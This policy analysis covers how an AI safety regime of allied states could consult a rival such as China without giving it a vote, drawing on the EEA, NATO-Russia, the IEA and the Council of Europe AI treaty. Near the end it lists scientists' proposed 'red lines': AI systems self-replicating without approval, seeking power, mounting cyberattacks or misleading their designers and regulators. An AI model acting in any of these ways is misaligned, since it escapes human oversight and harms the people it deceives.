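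- the Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed research institution that built a widely used platform for testing models
- the China Academy for Information and Communications Technology, a think tank that tests models and sits inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

The observer option is easier to arrange and to end. It suits questions of method, where a good scientist's opinion is useful whatever the government thinks. But only the state, not a university, can promise that Chinese companies will run a test, and a university's criticism of a draft doesn't tell members what Beijing would accept. The academy is also less clearly separate from the state, since members would have to assume that the ministry learns whatever its think tank learns.

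Adan and colleagues suggest trying out new participants in groups set up for a single project, such as designing one test. If the cooperation went badly, it would end with the project, and members would know more when they next chose whom to include.

The scheme appears to remain a proposal. AISI's account of the network's July 2026 meeting in Seoul lists the same ten members and mentions no associates or observers. Companies and civil society groups attended, much as observers would, but AISI does not describe any formal status for them. Britain, as coordinator, acts as something like the small secretariat that Adan and colleagues wanted, though they would have shared the work among several core members.

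Even if the network adopted the tiers, core members' "full voting rights" would mean little until members agreed on which matters go to a vote and how many votes a decision needs. The scheme also doesn't specify how much notice associates would receive or whether anyone would have to answer their comments.

### Decision-shaping in the European Economic Area

The European Economic Area (EEA) has worked out these details over three decades. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein cannot vote on the EU's single-market laws, so they try to influence those laws before the EU formally adopts them. EFTA calls this "decision shaping". Their methods include sending non-voting experts to the Commission's groups and committees, lending staff to EU institutions, and submitting joint written comments (EFTA, 2025).

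Preparing a joint comment takes the outsiders a lot of work. According to a procedural note, EFTA (2023), experts from the three countries first agree to prepare a comment. Officials then check the draft in three rounds, with deadlines that add up to eight working days, and a final committee has 24 hours to object. The Commission usually responds in a meeting with the three countries' experts. The countries submitted seven joint comments in 2023 and three in 2024, according to the EEA Joint Committee (2025), the body in which they and the EU manage the agreement. At that rate, reading and answering the comments is unlikely to burden the EU much.

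After the EU adopts a law, all three countries must approve the joint committee's draft decision to add it to one of the agreement's annexes, so any one of them can hold it up. If they decline, under Article 102 the committee first works out which part of the annex the new law affects, and the two sides must make every effort to agree. If they cannot, the committee looks for another solution, such as accepting that the three countries' existing laws are equivalent.

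Suppose the committee receives a law on 1 January 2027 that is already in force in the EU. It then has six months, until 1 July 2027, to find a solution. If it finds none, the affected part of the annex is provisionally suspended six months later, on 1 January 2028, unless the committee decides otherwise. People and companies keep the rights they have already acquired, and the committee must keep seeking an agreement to end the suspension. Under Article 103, if a national parliament rejects a law after the committee has accepted it, the suspension takes effect one month after the country gives notice, but never before the EU applies the law.

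The outsiders can therefore refuse a law without stopping the EU from applying it to its own members. If they refuse, they lose the related part of their access to the single market, and both sides know this in advance. An AI safety regime could copy the arrangement. If members updated a safety test and an outsider refused the new version, members could stop accepting the outsider's test results after a fixed period but leave the rest of the cooperation in place.

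In practice, the outsiders can take the softer option of delaying. The EEA Joint Committee (2026) reports that 595 EU laws were waiting to enter the agreement on 8 April 2026. The date for complying with 214 of them had passed in the EU less than six months earlier, and the other 381 had waited longer. A 2003 regulation on genetically modified food is among the unresolved cases. According to the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which monitors the three countries' compliance, a 2008 EU directive that opened up postal services entered the agreement only through a decision of 2020.

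A long wait may mean that officials are negotiating adaptations or that a parliament must first change national law, so it does not prove that a government is refusing. But the agreement's deadlines have not cleared the backlog. One reason may be that the six-month period starts only when the committee receives a law, so a law that nobody refers to the committee can wait indefinitely.

At a meeting in May 2026, the Commission's representative was especially critical of the delays, above all in energy, according to Stortinget's *Informasjonspakke fra faggruppe på EØS/EU* (2026), a briefing for members of Norway's parliament. Days later, ministers from both sides called for faster work on the backlog and stressed that it was important to bring the AI Act into the agreement.

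An outsider can also argue that a rule falls outside what it has agreed to follow. Norway opposed the EU's minimum wage directive because it prefers to leave pay to trade unions and employers, and it persuaded the EU that the directive was not relevant to the EEA (Fredriksen, 2025, *The Relationship between the EU and the EFTA States*). A rival that had promised to test its most capable models might claim that the promise did not cover a military model, so the promise should include a definition of the models it covers.

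The EEA shows that governments can consult outsiders for decades without giving them a vote, but it is much weaker evidence that a rival would accept such an arrangement. Fredriksen quotes the EU's highest court, which attributes the EU's special relationship with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway to "proximity, long-standing common values and European identity". China and the United States cannot rely on any of these. The three EEA countries would also lose access to a large market if they left, whereas a regime that only writes safety tests has little to withdraw.

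### An invented example: a test for cyber capability

In this invented example, ten states run a regime that adopts tests by a two-thirds majority, and a rival, Country R, is an associate. The members' institutes draft a test of whether a model can break into computer networks without human help. The test has 40 tasks, and a company whose model completes at least 20 must add safeguards before releasing it.

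On 1 March, members notify R and give it six weeks to comment, until 12 April. They send it the method, the scoring rules and five sample tasks from the same sources as the real ones but not used in the test. In a covering note, they tell R that they have withheld the 40 real tasks and their own trial results.

In its written comment, R reports that its engineers recognise two of the sample tasks from a hacking contest in R. The organisers published the solutions in the local language, so a model could have memorised them. R also asks members to raise the threshold from 20 tasks to 30. Members suspect a commercial motive, because they believe the best model from R's largest AI company would complete about 24.

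The expert group meets in late April. R's experts attend the session on where the tasks came from and explain how to search the contest's archive. After they leave, the members' experts check the real test in a closed session and find that nine of its 40 tasks have published solutions. A model that had memorised those solutions could reach the 20-task threshold by solving 11 of the other 31 tasks, or 35%, although the test's designers had meant it to solve half. The group replaces the nine tasks.

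On 10 May, members send R a written reply. They accept its first point and thank it for the archive. They reject the second because, in their trials, models that completed 20 to 25 tasks broke into a realistic practice network in most attempts. R asks for another round of comments, but the procedure allows only one.

The members vote on 20 May, with R's delegates out of the room. The voting papers include R's comment and the members' reply. Two members think R is right about the threshold and vote against the test. The other eight vote in favour, one more than the seven needed, and the test passes. On 1 June, the regime publishes the method and the threshold together with R's comment and the reply, but keeps the tasks secret. It adds a note that R does not endorse the threshold.

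R has improved a test it may never use, but its companies now understand the method and can run a similar test at home with whatever threshold R's government prefers. Members have a sounder test than they would have produced alone, and it took three months. They also had to judge each of R's points on the evidence, because R's government wanted a threshold that suited it but was right about the leaked solutions.

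### How an outsider can gain a veto without a vote

If the same draft could have left the expert group only by consensus, and R's experts had been in the group, R could have kept it there until members raised the threshold. The vote on 20 May would then not have taken place, and the two-thirds rule for that vote would not have protected members.

A single determined state can block agreement for years. Fredriksen describes how Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein withdrew more than €200 million in funding from Hungary after a dispute over who would control payments to civil society groups. The Commission would not support Hungary's complaint, so Hungary blocked the joint conclusions that ministers adopt after their twice-yearly EEA meetings. Hungary had a decision right as an EU member, but an associate would have the same power in any group that needed its agreement.

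Members can keep an outsider's experts from blocking a draft test by letting the working group send it forward with their objections attached. There is then less pressure to find wording that everyone can accept, and an outsider whose experts are repeatedly overruled is less likely to use the finished test.

This rule doesn't stop an outsider from working through a sympathetic member. Fredriksen notes that Norway and its partners regarded the United Kingdom as an ally in Brussels until it left the EU. Such an ally can block a measure on the outsider's behalf if members decide by consensus, but can only argue and vote if they decide by majority. To prevent such blocking, members would have to give up their own vetoes.

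An outsider can also block a measure by controlling when members discuss it. The EU can trust friendly governments not to abuse their right to request talks under the EEA agreement, but a rival with the same right could request them repeatedly. Four extra six-week rounds would add 24 weeks, and by then companies might have released models that the draft test was not designed for.

Members should set the agenda and timetable themselves, and allow one exchange of views on each proposal unless they choose to hold more. Adan and colleagues would have core members lead the working groups, and suggest that companies need not sit in a group that sets the network's priorities. Members could keep a rival state out of such a group too, but they might then never discuss what worries that state most. To prevent this, they could let it put one item on each agenda for discussion only, which would take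 up some meeting time.

Secretariat staff can influence a decision without attending the vote. They circulate drafts, summarise comments and write the minutes, so an official can affect the outcome by working slowly or summarising selectively. The three non-EU countries in the EEA lend national experts to the Commission and some EU agencies for two to four years. EFTA's procedural note calls these experts an important channel of influence, although they work for the EU institutions during that time. The EU gets specialist staff from countries it trusts. A regime that gave a rival's official the same access would risk leaks as well as delay.

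Adan and colleagues would staff the secretariat only from core members. A few posts would be permanent, probably for Britain and the United States, and one to three more would rotate. This keeps an outsider from running the process, but the secretariat may lack people who know the rival's laboratories and read its language. It may also look like an office of the strongest members. The United States would have similar doubts about the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. A liaison officer from the outside state would provide some of the missing expertise. The officer could explain that state's position but could not handle drafts before members release them.

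Procedural rules do least to protect members' control over decisions when an outsider attaches conditions to its cooperation. Country R might offer to report serious cyber incidents only if members raise the threshold to 30 tasks. This is ordinary bargaining, and members would attach conditions of their own. But R gains a veto in effect if members depend so heavily on its reports that they drop any measure it dislikes.

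To avoid depending on the outsider, members can design rules that work without it, although they may have to pay for information the outsider would have supplied free. They can put each undertaking in a separate document so that a dispute over testing does not end incident reporting, but they then cannot use one promise as leverage for another. They can also agree beforehand what each side loses if it withdraws, as the EEA countries did in Article 102 of their agreement. But a suspension may also hurt members' own companies, so members may hesitate to use it.

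Members can also agree privately on a list of measures they would adopt even if the outsider walked out. This requires them to settle their own disagreements early, and if the list leaks, the outsider will know that members might give way on everything else.

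## What happened when other organisations consulted outsiders

NATO, the International Energy Agency (IEA) and the Council of Europe have each included an outside state in their discussions while leaving decisions to their members. NATO consulted Russia, a military rival, about European security. The IEA works with China on energy data and policy, although China is a rival of the United States, the agency's most powerful member. The Council of Europe included the United States, an ally of most of its members, in negotiations on an AI treaty.

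### NATO and Russia

In the mid-1990s NATO was preparing to admit former members of the Soviet bloc, and Russia objected. NATO's foreign ministers agreed in December 1996 to seek an arrangement with Moscow. According to the arms control analyst Jack Mendelsohn (1997), they did so mainly to offset the damage enlargement was doing to relations. The resulting *Founding Act on Mutual Relations, Cooperation and Security* (NATO and Russia, 1997) set up a Permanent Joint Council for the two sides to consult each other.

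Russia's foreign and defence ministers would each meet their NATO counterparts twice a year, and its ambassador and military representatives would meet theirs every month. Russia helped set the agenda and chaired the council jointly with NATO's secretary general and a representative of one ally, with the allies taking turns. The topics included peacekeeping, nuclear doctrine and defence budgets. In a crisis the council would hold extra meetings, and the two sides promised to consult promptly if any state in the council saw a threat to its territory, independence or security.

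The Founding Act also stated that neither side had a "right of veto" over the other's actions, and that each could decide and act independently. The council could make joint decisions only by consensus. NATO's members continued to meet without Russia in their own body, the North Atlantic Council, where they could adopt measures that Russia had opposed.

On 24 March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its violence against Kosovo's Albanians. The UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, had not authorised the campaign. Russia had discussed Kosovo with the allies in the NATO-Russia Permanent Joint Council during the previous year without changing their minds, and it suspended its participation when the bombing began. It returned in July 1999, at first only to discuss the peacekeeping force in Kosovo, which included Russian troops, and resumed discussing the wider agenda in 2000.

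The clause on vetoes therefore worked as NATO's members intended. But the council stopped meeting during the kind of crisis for which the two sides had promised extra meetings.

### The council of 2002

Relations improved after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in May 2002 NATO and Russia replaced the Permanent Joint Council with the NATO-Russia Council. According to NATO (2002), the two sides would work in it "as equal partners" and take decisions by consensus. NATO listed nine areas of cooperation, including terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, defence against shorter-range missiles, and search and rescue at sea.

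On paper, Russia could now block decisions in the new NATO-Russia Council. It had no such power in NATO itself, whose own council kept control of the alliance's defence, operations and choice of new members. The parties also had to agree on the NATO-Russia Council's agenda, as the Berlin research centre BITS points out in *Formal NATO-Russia Relations*, so an ally could keep a subject out of the only forum where Russia could block it.

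The Founding Act had provided for joint decisions by consensus, although BITS also implies that the earlier council had not allowed decision-making with Russia as an equal partner. The larger change was in how the allies took part, which Agence Europe's *Setting up of new NATO/Russia Council at formal ceremony in Rome* (2002) describes as a move from "19+1" to "at twenty".

Under the "19+1" formula, the 19 NATO allies generally settled a common position before they met Russia. Suppose Russia asked to send officers to observe a NATO exercise, and ten allies were willing but nine were not. The allies would first meet and might agree to offer a written briefing. Russia would then hear the same offer from every ally, and none could improve it without going back to the other 18. If the allies instead spoke separately, Russia would learn that ten of them favoured a visit. It could ask the other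 nine what worried them, and the twenty states might settle on a visit to part of the exercise.

An agreed position protects members, especially small ones that the outsider could pressure. It also makes the meeting less useful, because members have finished their real discussion before the outsider arrives. When members speak separately, the outsider has a chance to persuade them, but it can also see where they disagree and try to divide them. As relations worsened after the 2002 formula was adopted, the allies coordinated more closely again, and Russian diplomats complained that they were back to facing a bloc.

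An AI safety regime can use different methods for different questions. Its members could agree on a common position about a threshold or a trade measure, where an outsider has most to gain from dividing them, and let their engineers speak freely about whether a test measures what it should.

### Practical cooperation

The NATO-Russia Council achieved most on narrow tasks that both sides wanted done. In 2003 NATO and Russia agreed on a framework for rescuing submarine crews, and they then held exercises together. In 2005 a British team used a remotely operated vehicle to free a small Russian submarine trapped off Kamchatka with seven men aboard. Through the council, the two sides also trained thousands of officers from Afghanistan and its neighbours to fight the drug trade, helped to maintain the Afghan air force's Russian-made helicopters, and built a system for sharing air traffic data so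 that controllers could spot a hijacked aircraft early.

Russia also let NATO countries send non-military supplies to Afghanistan across its territory. This mattered to the alliance because its main route, through Pakistan, was vulnerable to attack and closure. Russia had its own reason to help, since it did not want disorder in Afghanistan to spread into Central Asia.

NATO and Russia found it much harder to cooperate on missile defence. They ran joint exercises on it in the 2000s, and in 2010 their leaders agreed to discuss working together on the defence of Europe. Russia wanted a joint system, with each side responsible for shooting down missiles over its own sector, and later asked for a legal guarantee that NATO's interceptors would not threaten its nuclear forces. NATO wanted two separate systems that exchanged information, because it would not leave the defence of an ally to Russia.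 The exercises had shown that officers from both sides could work together, but running exercises could not settle who would control the interceptors.

### The breaks of 2008, 2014 and 2022

When Russia and Georgia went to war in August 2008, Russia asked for an emergency meeting of the NATO-Russia Council. Russian officials complained that the United States had blocked it. NATO then suspended the council's formal meetings, and Russia halted much of its military cooperation with the alliance, but both sides kept the supply route to Afghanistan open. Ministers resumed their meetings in 2009.

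After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, NATO ended practical cooperation with it, including submarine rescue work and counter-narcotics training, but kept the NATO-Russia Council as a place to talk. The council met in June 2014 and then not again for almost two years. From 2016 to 2019, its ambassadors met occasionally to discuss Ukraine and brief each other on large military exercises. The briefings were useful because a government that knows about an exercise in advance is less likely to mistake it for an attack, but the two sides were doing much less together than they had ten years earlier.

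In October 2021 NATO expelled eight members of Russia's mission as undeclared intelligence officers. Russia closed the mission and made NATO close its offices in Moscow. In December Russia published a draft agreement that would require the states that were in NATO when the Founding Act was signed, on 27 May 1997, to withdraw the forces they had since sent to other European countries. The council discussed Russia's demands on 12 January 2022, and the allies rejected the main ones. Russia launched its full invasion of Ukraine six weeks later, and the council has not met since. The historian Ignaz Lozo notes in *Russia's history myths unmasked* (2026) that the Founding Act might officially still be in effect.

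### Western and Russian explanations

Western governments say that cooperation failed because Russia broke its promises. In the Founding Act, Russia promised not to use force against any state in violation of the UN Charter, and accepted every state's right to choose how to protect itself. It then invaded Georgia, annexed Crimea and tried to conquer Ukraine. On this account, Russia never really accepted a forum in which it had no veto. It expected consultation to give it a say over which countries joined NATO, and used force when it didn't get that say.

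Russian officials say that NATO never took consultation seriously. It bombed Yugoslavia without the Security Council's approval, admitted new members up to Russia's border, and refused a joint missile defence. They describe the council as a place where the allies told Russia what they had already decided. They also accuse NATO of breaking a promise. In the Founding Act, the alliance said that in the "current and foreseeable security environment" it would not permanently station additional "substantial combat forces". In 2017 it sent multinational battlegroups to Poland and the Baltic states. NATO replied that the forces were small and rotated, and that Russia had changed the security environment by attacking Ukraine.

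The Western account is stronger on who broke the agreement, because no failure of consultation entitled Russia to invade its neighbours. Russia's complaint about decisions taken in advance has some truth, at least for the years of the "19+1" formula, but Russia had signed a text that allowed NATO to decide alone. In both accounts, consultation did not change either side's mind about what it considered vital. For NATO this included its right to admit new members, and for Russia its influence over neighbouring countries.

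An AI safety regime could learn from the dispute over "substantial combat forces". The signatories did not define the phrase or say who would judge whether the security environment had changed, so each side could later interpret the promise in its own favour.

### The International Energy Agency and China

Oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974, after Arab producers cut off supplies to some of them. Each net-importing member must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of its net imports, and members can agree to release oil together in an emergency. Under the agency's founding agreement, only members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich democracies, can join.

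China does not belong to the OECD, so it could not join the International Energy Agency. But by the 2010s it was one of the world's largest oil importers, and the agency's figures and emergency plans were less useful without it. In November 2015 China, Indonesia and Thailand became the agency's first association countries.

Association covers three main kinds of work:

- **Data.** Chinese statisticians and the agency exchange figures on how much energy China produces, trades and uses, and work on making them comparable with those of members.
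- **Training.** Chinese officials can attend the agency's courses on subjects such as energy statistics and efficiency, and can work at its Paris headquarters for a period.
- **Meetings.** China can send ministers to the agency's ministerial conferences and experts to many of its committees and working groups.

China has no vote on the Governing Board, where members decide on budgets, policy and emergency action. It also has none of a member's main duties, such as holding 90 days of oil stocks or releasing oil when members do. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, members twice agreed to release emergency oil, and China did not have to contribute. The arrangement is weakest on the size of China's oil reserve, which is the information members would most like to have in an oil crisis. Association does not require China to reveal this figure, and China does not publish it regularly, so analysts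 estimate it from trade data and satellite images of storage tanks.

The agency and China have worked together on statistics, training courses and joint studies, including a 2021 roadmap for making the Chinese economy carbon neutral, which the agency wrote at the Chinese government's invitation. This work helps the agency get the good Chinese figures it needs for its forecasts, and it gives Chinese officials outside analysis of their own policies. It is harder to tell whether China has influenced the agency's decisions, because Chinese experts speak mostly in closed meetings and neither side publishes what changed as a result.

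Association has lasted through a trade war between China and the United States and through American controls on exports of advanced chips to China. One reason is that it requires little of either side. China can withhold a sensitive figure without breaking a promise, and members can hold an emergency discussion without inviting China. So far the arrangement has not faced a test comparable to Kosovo, such as a decision by members that China considered a threat to its security. The most public threat to leave the agency has come from a voting member, the United States. In 2025 its energy secretary, Chris Wright, who had criticised the agency's forecasts of oil demand, said the country would withdraw if the agency did not change the way it works.

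The OECD rule also gives members a neutral reason for refusing China a vote, since they can point out that China does not belong to the OECD without declaring it unfit. But a fixed rule can exclude states that members would like to admit. India, another association country, asked for full membership in 2023, and members agreed in 2024 to begin talks although India is not in the OECD either. If they make an exception for India, they will find it harder to present the rule to China as a formality.

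The IEA's arrangement is the easiest of the three for an AI safety regime to copy. A group of safety institutes could exchange test methods with an outsider, train its engineers and invite them to workshops without promising anything about emergencies. Without such a promise, however, the group should not expect the outsider to share the information the group would need in an emergency.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

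The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. In 2022 it set up a Committee on Artificial Intelligence to negotiate a binding convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Several states from outside Europe took part.

The Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021) gave each member state one vote. The United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico and the Holy See could send representatives as non-voting "participants", and Israel could send them as a non-voting "observer". The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2023) also lists Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay as non-voting observers. The EU had no vote of its own, although 27 of the 46 members are EU states.

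The Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2021)3 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2021) gave outsiders extensive rights. They received the draft agenda six weeks before a meeting, except in urgent cases, and the working papers at least 20 days before it. They had the same access to documents as members. They could also make proposals, which the committee could vote on if a member sponsored them.

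In this kind of committee, however, members vote only on procedure. On substance they must try to make a unanimous recommendation. If they fail, the majority makes one and the committee records who disagreed. Lacking a vote was therefore a smaller disadvantage for the United States than it might seem, because the members were not settling the text by voting either. The difference became formal only in May 2024, when the Committee of Ministers, in which each member government has a seat and outsiders have none, adopted the convention.

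Much of the negotiation took place in a smaller drafting group. According to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2023), the committee limited this group to "potential Parties" to the convention, and in January 2023 it refused to reverse that decision after some observers objected. The United States took part as a potential party, while civil society groups and companies were excluded.

Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* cites a Euractiv report that the United States had asked for closed drafting to keep countries' positions from becoming public. Euractiv's anonymous sources said that the committee had never formally agreed to this, and that the secretariat, under American pressure, had recorded it in the minutes as agreed. Officials who spoke to Wade Hoxtell for *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025) defended the closed group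 as a way to work faster and speak more frankly after earlier leaks.

The arrangement gave an outside government more access to the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI treaty than the organisation's own parliamentarians had. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, who reported on the treaty for the Parliamentary Assembly in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), could comment in the full committee but could not attend the drafting group. Some of the final compromises, particularly on what the treaty would cover, reached the committee too late for any real analysis or debate.

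### How far the United States shaped the text

The hardest dispute was over private companies. The United States wanted the treaty to bind only public bodies and those acting for them. In June 2023 it proposed letting each party choose whether to extend the treaty further, according to Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down* (2023). The European Commission, negotiating for the EU, wanted companies covered by default. The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published in December still contained three competing versions. The final wording appears in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025).

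| Version | Treatment of private companies |
|---|---|
| US proposal, June 2023 | A party may extend the treaty to them if it wishes |
| December 2023, option A | The treaty applies to them as it does to public bodies |
| December 2023, option B | The treaty applies directly to public bodies, and parties take "appropriate steps" on companies |
| December 2023, option C | The treaty applies to both, but parties may deal with the risks from companies progressively |
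| Final Article 3 | The treaty applies directly to public bodies and those acting for them. Parties must address the risks from other companies, but may choose how |

The Council of Europe's AI treaty applies to a ministry that uses a program to sort job applications, but whether its obligations apply to a supermarket using the same program depends on the country. Each party must declare whether it will apply the treaty's obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen the first option and Ukraine the second, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database.

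Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in approach prevailed, reflecting significant American influence. That influence came from a threat. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom had said they would not sign a treaty that bound companies, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). Many European governments cared more about attracting signatures from other continents than about strict rules. Giving way also mattered less to them because the EU's own AI Act would regulate companies in their countries whatever the treaty said.

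The result may not be wholly due to the United States. Statewatch points out that the first draft, from 2022, already covered only AI systems operated by the public sector. Washington may have influenced that draft too, since Euractiv reports that US negotiators had pushed for a narrow treaty from the first day, but the published documents do not establish whether it did. The United Kingdom, which is a member and had a vote, took much the same view as Washington. The United States also did not get everything it had asked for. Its proposal said that a party "may" declare how far the treaty reached beyond public bodies, whereas the final text requires every party to address the risks from companies and to say publicly how it will do so. Hoxtell attributes this difference to the Commission's resistance.

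American officials failed to get the treaty to cover AI used for national security. They wanted this partly so that states that abuse human rights, such as China, could not join without accepting limits on such uses. EU governments had just excluded national security from the AI Act and would not let the treaty cover it. Under the final Article 3, parties need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests.

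One explanation fits both results. Members gave way to the outsider on companies, where they wanted its signature and gave up little, but did not concede on national security, where they were defending a power of their own. The Parliamentary Assembly had much less influence on the same text. Ævarsdóttir's report proposed narrowing the exemption for national security and deleting a clause that excluded national defence, but the final text contains neither change.

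The United States signed the convention on the day it opened, in September 2024, but had not ratified it by October 2026, and Hoxtell thinks it highly unlikely to do so under President Trump. Signing alone does not bind a state to carry out a treaty's obligations. Members accepted weaker wording on companies but still have no binding commitment from the state that pressed hardest for that wording. Canada, Israel, Japan and Uruguay also signed, and some of them might not have signed a stricter text.

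By October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it. The convention enters into force after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three member states.

Ratifying would also give the United States a veto, which it lacked during the negotiations. An amendment to the convention takes effect only when every party has accepted it, so even a party outside the Council of Europe can block changes. Each party can also keep out a state that did not help to draft the convention, such as China, because such a state needs an invitation from the Committee of Ministers, which must first obtain the parties' unanimous consent. Members of an AI safety regime that invite an outsider to help write a treaty should therefore check what rights it would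 gain by joining, as well as what it can do during the drafting.

### Comparing the cases

| | NATO and Russia | IEA and China | Council of Europe and the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Military rivals | China is a rival of some members | Mostly allies |
| Subject | European security, including the use of force | Energy data, training and policy | A treaty on AI and human rights |
| Outsider's part | Regular meetings, and from 2002 consensus in a joint council | Data exchange, courses and committee meetings | Full access to documents and a place in the drafting group |
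| Kept by members | Defence, operations and enlargement | Votes and emergency action | Adoption of the treaty |
| Durability | Breaks in 1999, 2008 and 2014, and no meetings since early 2022 | Continuous since 2015 | Negotiations finished in 2024, but the United States has not ratified |

Whether a forum lasted seems to have depended at least as much on its subject matter as on rivalry between the participants. China and the United States were rivals throughout the years of China's association with the IEA, and the arrangement survived. NATO and Russia kept supplies moving to Afghanistan in 2008 while they were suspending meetings over Georgia. The forums did best on practical problems that neither side could use against the other, such as counting barrels of oil or rescuing submarine crews, and worst when one side believed its security was at stake.

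AI safety includes both technical and political subjects. Experts from rival states might compare ways of measuring a model's errors for years without a dispute. A discussion of military models, or of how many chips a country may own, could break down as the talks on missile defence did. A regime that put both kinds of subject into one forum would risk losing the technical work whenever the political talks broke down, as NATO and Russia lost their submarine rescue exercises in 2014. Separate forums would reduce that risk, although a government that is angry enough could still leave all of them.

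Durability is also a poor measure of success. The IEA's arrangement may have lasted because nobody has asked much of it. The NATO-Russia Council broke down repeatedly, but it also helped produce cooperation that both sides valued at the time. The negotiators of the AI convention agreed on a text about four months after their original deadline of November 2023. The important question is whether the outsider will accept the obligations it helped to write.

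These three cases cannot show whether consultation works. The degree of rivalry and the subject matter both changed from case to case, so nobody can separate their effects. No case involves both a rival and a technology that is changing as quickly as AI. Nobody knows how NATO and Russia would have behaved without a council, or whether the United States would have signed a stricter convention if members had insisted on one. In all three cases both sides agreed to talk, so the evidence leaves out outsiders that refused and organisations that never asked.

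Choosing different cases could lead to different conclusions. The European Economic Area, an arrangement between close partners, would make consultation without a vote look more durable. China promised to follow missile export rules it had no part in making, and India accepted nuclear inspections outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Including these two cases would shift attention from the design of the forum to what the outsider received in return.

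## Existing AI safety channels with China

China already discusses AI safety with foreign governments and researchers through several channels. None of them gives it a vote on another country's rules.

| Channel | Who attends | What they exchange | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Leaders or ministers, companies and researchers | Speeches and a joint declaration | Each government chooses whether to sign |
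| Network of safety institutes | Ten members, joined in 2024 by a few Chinese experts for some sessions | Test methods and results | The ten members |
| Unofficial expert dialogues | Scientists and policy specialists who speak for themselves | Research and a joint statement | The participants, who bind nobody else |
| US-China dialogue | Officials led by the US treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier | Views on risks, and possibly test methods and warnings | Each government, for itself |

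### The summits

Britain invited China to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, although some British politicians objected. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke on the first day. China signed the Bletchley Declaration along with 27 other countries and the European Union. The signatories agreed that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and that they should work together to understand the risks. On the second day, a smaller group of governments met the leading AI companies and agreed on a plan for testing models before release. China was not in that group, so it had no say in the testing plan.

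At the Seoul summit in May 2024, China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign the ministers' statement. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed voluntary safety commitments alongside American and European developers. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the main declaration, while the United States and Britain refused. Both China and the United States endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit a year later.

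These signatures are weak evidence of who will cooperate on safety, because the later declarations covered much more than dangerous models. The summits are also poorly suited to consultation. They take place about once a year, and each host sets its own agenda, so China could not use them to comment on a draft test that members plan to adopt in three months. They are more useful for making introductions and launching other bodies.

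### The safety institutes and CnAISDA

The network of safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and China was not one of its ten initial members. Individual Chinese experts joined some sessions, where they could discuss research, but they did not represent their government and had no part in the network's decisions. The network has since changed its name and narrowed its focus, but it still has the same ten members.

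One practical obstacle in 2024 was that China had no safety institute to invite. In February 2025, at an event during the Paris summit, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. It links existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy for Information and Communications Technology. A few months earlier, Adan and colleagues had listed several of these as possible observers in their three-tier scheme.

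CnAISDA mainly represents China in international AI safety discussions, brings Chinese researchers together and advises the government. Its official backing makes it more useful to foreigners than a single university. A foreign institute that wants a Chinese opinion on a test may reach several of the country's best laboratories by contacting CnAISDA alone.

CnAISDA's loose structure also limits it. It depends on its member organisations to test models, whereas Britain's institute has a large technical staff and runs its own tests. CnAISDA also has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, registers public chatbots and checks them before release, largely for political content. If CnAISDA told the network that Chinese developers would run a new biological test, the network would still need to ask who had the authority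 to make them do it.

The network could therefore invite CnAISDA to compare methods without expecting it to make promises for the Chinese state. But the network's members would have to agree to invite it, and the American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers controls on chip exports to China.

### Unofficial dialogues between experts

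Scientists have gone further than governments in agreeing on specific dangers. The best-documented example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in Britain in October 2023. Its conveners include Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, as well as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. Participants attend as individuals, discuss research for a few days, and then publish a statement that those who agree can sign.

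At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed five "red lines" that no AI system should cross:

- copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help
- taking actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially helping someone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carrying out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
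- consistently misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could cross one of the other lines.

In Venice that September, the participants called on governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked developers to give much stronger evidence that people can control advanced systems.

Neither government has adopted the red lines. When US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described what official talks might cover in September 2026, he mentioned autonomous AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Their overlap with the Beijing list is weak evidence that the scientists influenced him, since anyone who worries about frontier AI would probably name the same dangers. The scientists'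 meetings attract people who already take extreme risks seriously, so agreement is easier to reach there than between ministries.

In private, unofficial meetings, a scientist can admit that a method doesn't work without giving away a negotiating position. A regime could use these meetings to find out which technical points are worth raising officially.

### From Geneva to New York

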